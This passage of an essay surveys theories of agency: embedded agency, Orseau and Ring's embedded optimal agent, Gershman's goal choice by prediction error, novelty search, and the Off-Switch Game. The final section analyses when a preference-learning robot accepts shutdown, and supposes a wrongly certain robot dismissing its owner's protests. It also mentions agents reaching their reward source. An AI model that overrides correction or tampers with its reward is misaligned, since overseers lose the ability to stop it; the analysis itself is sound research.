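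But a random action can have different results from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. An unpredictable one-off theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer would reject an agent whose policy was to steal. An agent that learned only from random thefts would wrongly conclude that stealing is a good policy.

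Demski and Garrabrant argue that nobody has a satisfactory definition of "the action with the best consequences" for an agent whose choice is one of the facts it reasons about. They aren't worried that intelligent machines will leave the $10 behind in practice. People choose correctly without difficulty, and a policy-gradient learner that tried both options would soon learn to take the $10.

### What an ideal agent is good for

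One defence of the dualistic picture is that an ideal can be useful without being achievable. A theorist can study AIXI to understand how any agent should deal with uncertainty, even though programmers will only write approximations. Demski and Garrabrant accept this for the parts of AIXI that real agents approximate, such as updating beliefs over a good enough set of hypotheses. But they object that embedded agents also face problems that AIXI never has, so getting closer to AIXI doesn't solve them.

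Treating the agent and its environment as separate is a very good approximation for a robot that affects its house only through its wheels. The approximation is worse for a program that can edit files on the computer that runs it, an agent whose rivals can predict it, or one that can reach the source of its reward.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring (2012) showed in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that one can define an optimal agent without any such boundary. Their agent is a program of limited length that is stored in the environment. The environment runs the program and may also alter it. The best agent is the program π that maximises

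E[utility of what happens after π is put in place]

over all programs of at most l bits. This definition counts the cost of thinking automatically. If a careful planner needs ten minutes to choose a route and the battery lasts five, a crude rule that gets the robot to its dock scores higher.

Orseau and Ring's definition still involves maximisation, but a designer does it instead of the agent. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, this imagined designer is extremely intelligent, stands outside the world and chooses which program to put into it. The definition can be used to judge embedded agents, and in that sense it defends the description of agents as optimisers. It doesn't explain how the chosen program should reason from inside the world, which was Demski and Garrabrant's question.

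### Choosing goals by expected surprise

People don't only pursue goals that others give them. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks how an agent could choose its own. In his proposal, a goal g is a state to reach, with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The agent has an estimate V̂ of how much discounted reward it can expect if it pursues g. At each step, its *prediction error* is

δ = reward + γV̂(next state) − V̂(current state)

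A positive δ means that things went better than expected. Gershman suggests that the agent choose the goal with the highest expected discounted sum of these errors. As with reward shaping, the intermediate terms cancel, and the sum is

U = V − V̂

where V is the true value of pursuing the goal and V̂ is the agent's estimate at the start. While the agent pursues one goal and its estimates stay fixed, V̂ at the start is a constant, so maximising U is the same as maximising V. The two differ only when the agent compares goals.

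Suppose a robot can choose between four places. The last column gives equal weight to V and U, because Gershman also allows mixtures of the two.

| Goal | True value V | Estimate V̂ | U = V − V̂ | Half V, half U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dock | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| The study | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The locked cellar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The balcony | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.05 |

A robot that maximises V goes to the dock every time. A robot that maximises U or the mixture goes to the study, because it can do much better there than it expects. Once it has learned the way, its estimate for the study rises to 0.6, the study's U falls to 0 and its mixed score falls to 0.3. The robot that maximises the mixture then goes back to the dock, while the one that maximises U alone has no reason to repeat either trip and would look for something new.

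Gershman cites experiments in which adults asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall. Most took one within easy reach, but when the adults suggested playing a game to get the pencil, the children tended to jump for the high ones. In another experiment, all the children who had to fetch stickers from a box walked straight to it, while most of those who were playing followed a spiral on the floor. Once the children had chosen a needlessly difficult goal, they pursued it efficiently.

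These results show that children set themselves goals that an adult wouldn't set for them, but not that expected prediction error determines which goals they choose, since the children may just enjoy jumping. Better evidence for Gershman's account comes from studies in which people preferred tasks on which they were improving. Those tasks are neither too easy nor too hard, as the formula predicts.

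In other cases, the theory is rather flexible. It predicts that people will avoid information when they are too optimistic and seek it when they are too pessimistic. To explain why pigeons choose an option that gives early information but half as much food, Gershman has to assume that they underestimate the reward. Without a separate measure of the birds' expectations, the theory could also have explained the opposite choice.

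Gershman acknowledges that nobody has yet turned the proposal into a practical algorithm. One difficulty is that U depends on V, and an agent that knew V would already have corrected its estimate. The agent therefore has to guess how wrong its estimates are before it tries a goal.

The agent still has a higher objective, because it chooses its goals to maximise U. Gershman also concedes that one can always rewrite the two levels as a single Markov decision process whose state includes the agent's current goal and its estimates. But U does more than restate the agent's choices. We can use it to predict that the robot will lose interest in the study once it knows the way, whereas a reward invented afterwards could fit any sequence of goals.

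### Search without an objective

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that an ambitious objective often misleads a search, because the steps that lead to the objective don't resemble it. Their best-known evidence is an experiment from *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), which used simulated evolution to produce networks that steered a robot through a maze. In each run, the search kept the highest-scoring networks and copied them with slight changes.

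One version scored each network by how close its robot came to the exit. The other version, *novelty search*, ignored the exit and scored each network by how far its robot's final position was from the nearest final positions of earlier robots. In a hard maze with dead ends near the exit, the first version found a solution in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search found one in 39.

Suppose a dead end lies one metre from the exit, and the only route out starts by leading away from the exit. A robot that stops in the dead end scores well for closeness, so a search that rewards closeness keeps producing variants that go there. Under novelty search, once several robots have stopped in the dead end, another gains almost nothing by stopping there, and robots that end up somewhere new replace them.

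Novelty search still maximises a number, and one can treat its score as a fixed reward by including all the earlier final positions in the state. This reward explains which places the search abandons and when, but not fully why it finds the exit. A closed maze has only so many new places to reach, and the exit is one of them. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, so that robots could keep finding new places outside, novelty search usually failed too.

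The experimenters also did something like choosing an objective when they decided to compare robots by where they stopped. If they had compared the total distance driven, a robot that drove in ever more circles would have counted as novel. Pappalardo made a similar choice in defining practice goals.

### A machine that doesn't know its objective

Russell instead proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It doesn't know what those preferences are, and learns about them from what people do. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, analyses what such a machine should do when a person can switch it off.

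Suppose a cleaning robot finds papers on the floor. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that they are rubbish and a 20 per cent chance that they matter. Throwing them away is worth 10 to its owner if they are rubbish and −30 if they matter.

| Choice | If the papers are rubbish | If the papers matter | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them away at once | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Leave them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
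| Ask the owner first | 10 | 0 | 8 |

If the robot had to choose without help, it would throw the papers away. But asking is better, because the owner will stop it in exactly the cases where acting would do harm. For the same reason, the robot shouldn't prevent its owner from switching it off. If the owner reaches for the switch, that is evidence the papers matter.

Asking can still be worthwhile if the owner sometimes answers wrongly. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e in either case, asking is worth 8 − 14e, which is more than 2 as long as e is below about 0.43. The robot's own certainty is a bigger problem. If it is sure that the papers are rubbish, it gains nothing by asking and will interpret any protest as a mistake. A robot could become wrongly certain if its list of possible preferences left out the wish to keep old letters, because it could not then learn of that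 wish from any answer.

Russell's robot is explicitly an optimiser, because it maximises the expected satisfaction of its owner's preferences. We can use that objective to explain why the robot asks questions and accepts being switched off, and to predict when it will stop doing so. But the objective requires an account of how people's behaviour reveals what they want. Without one, the robot could mistake people's means for their ends, like the assistant that kept cooking vegetables for Alice.
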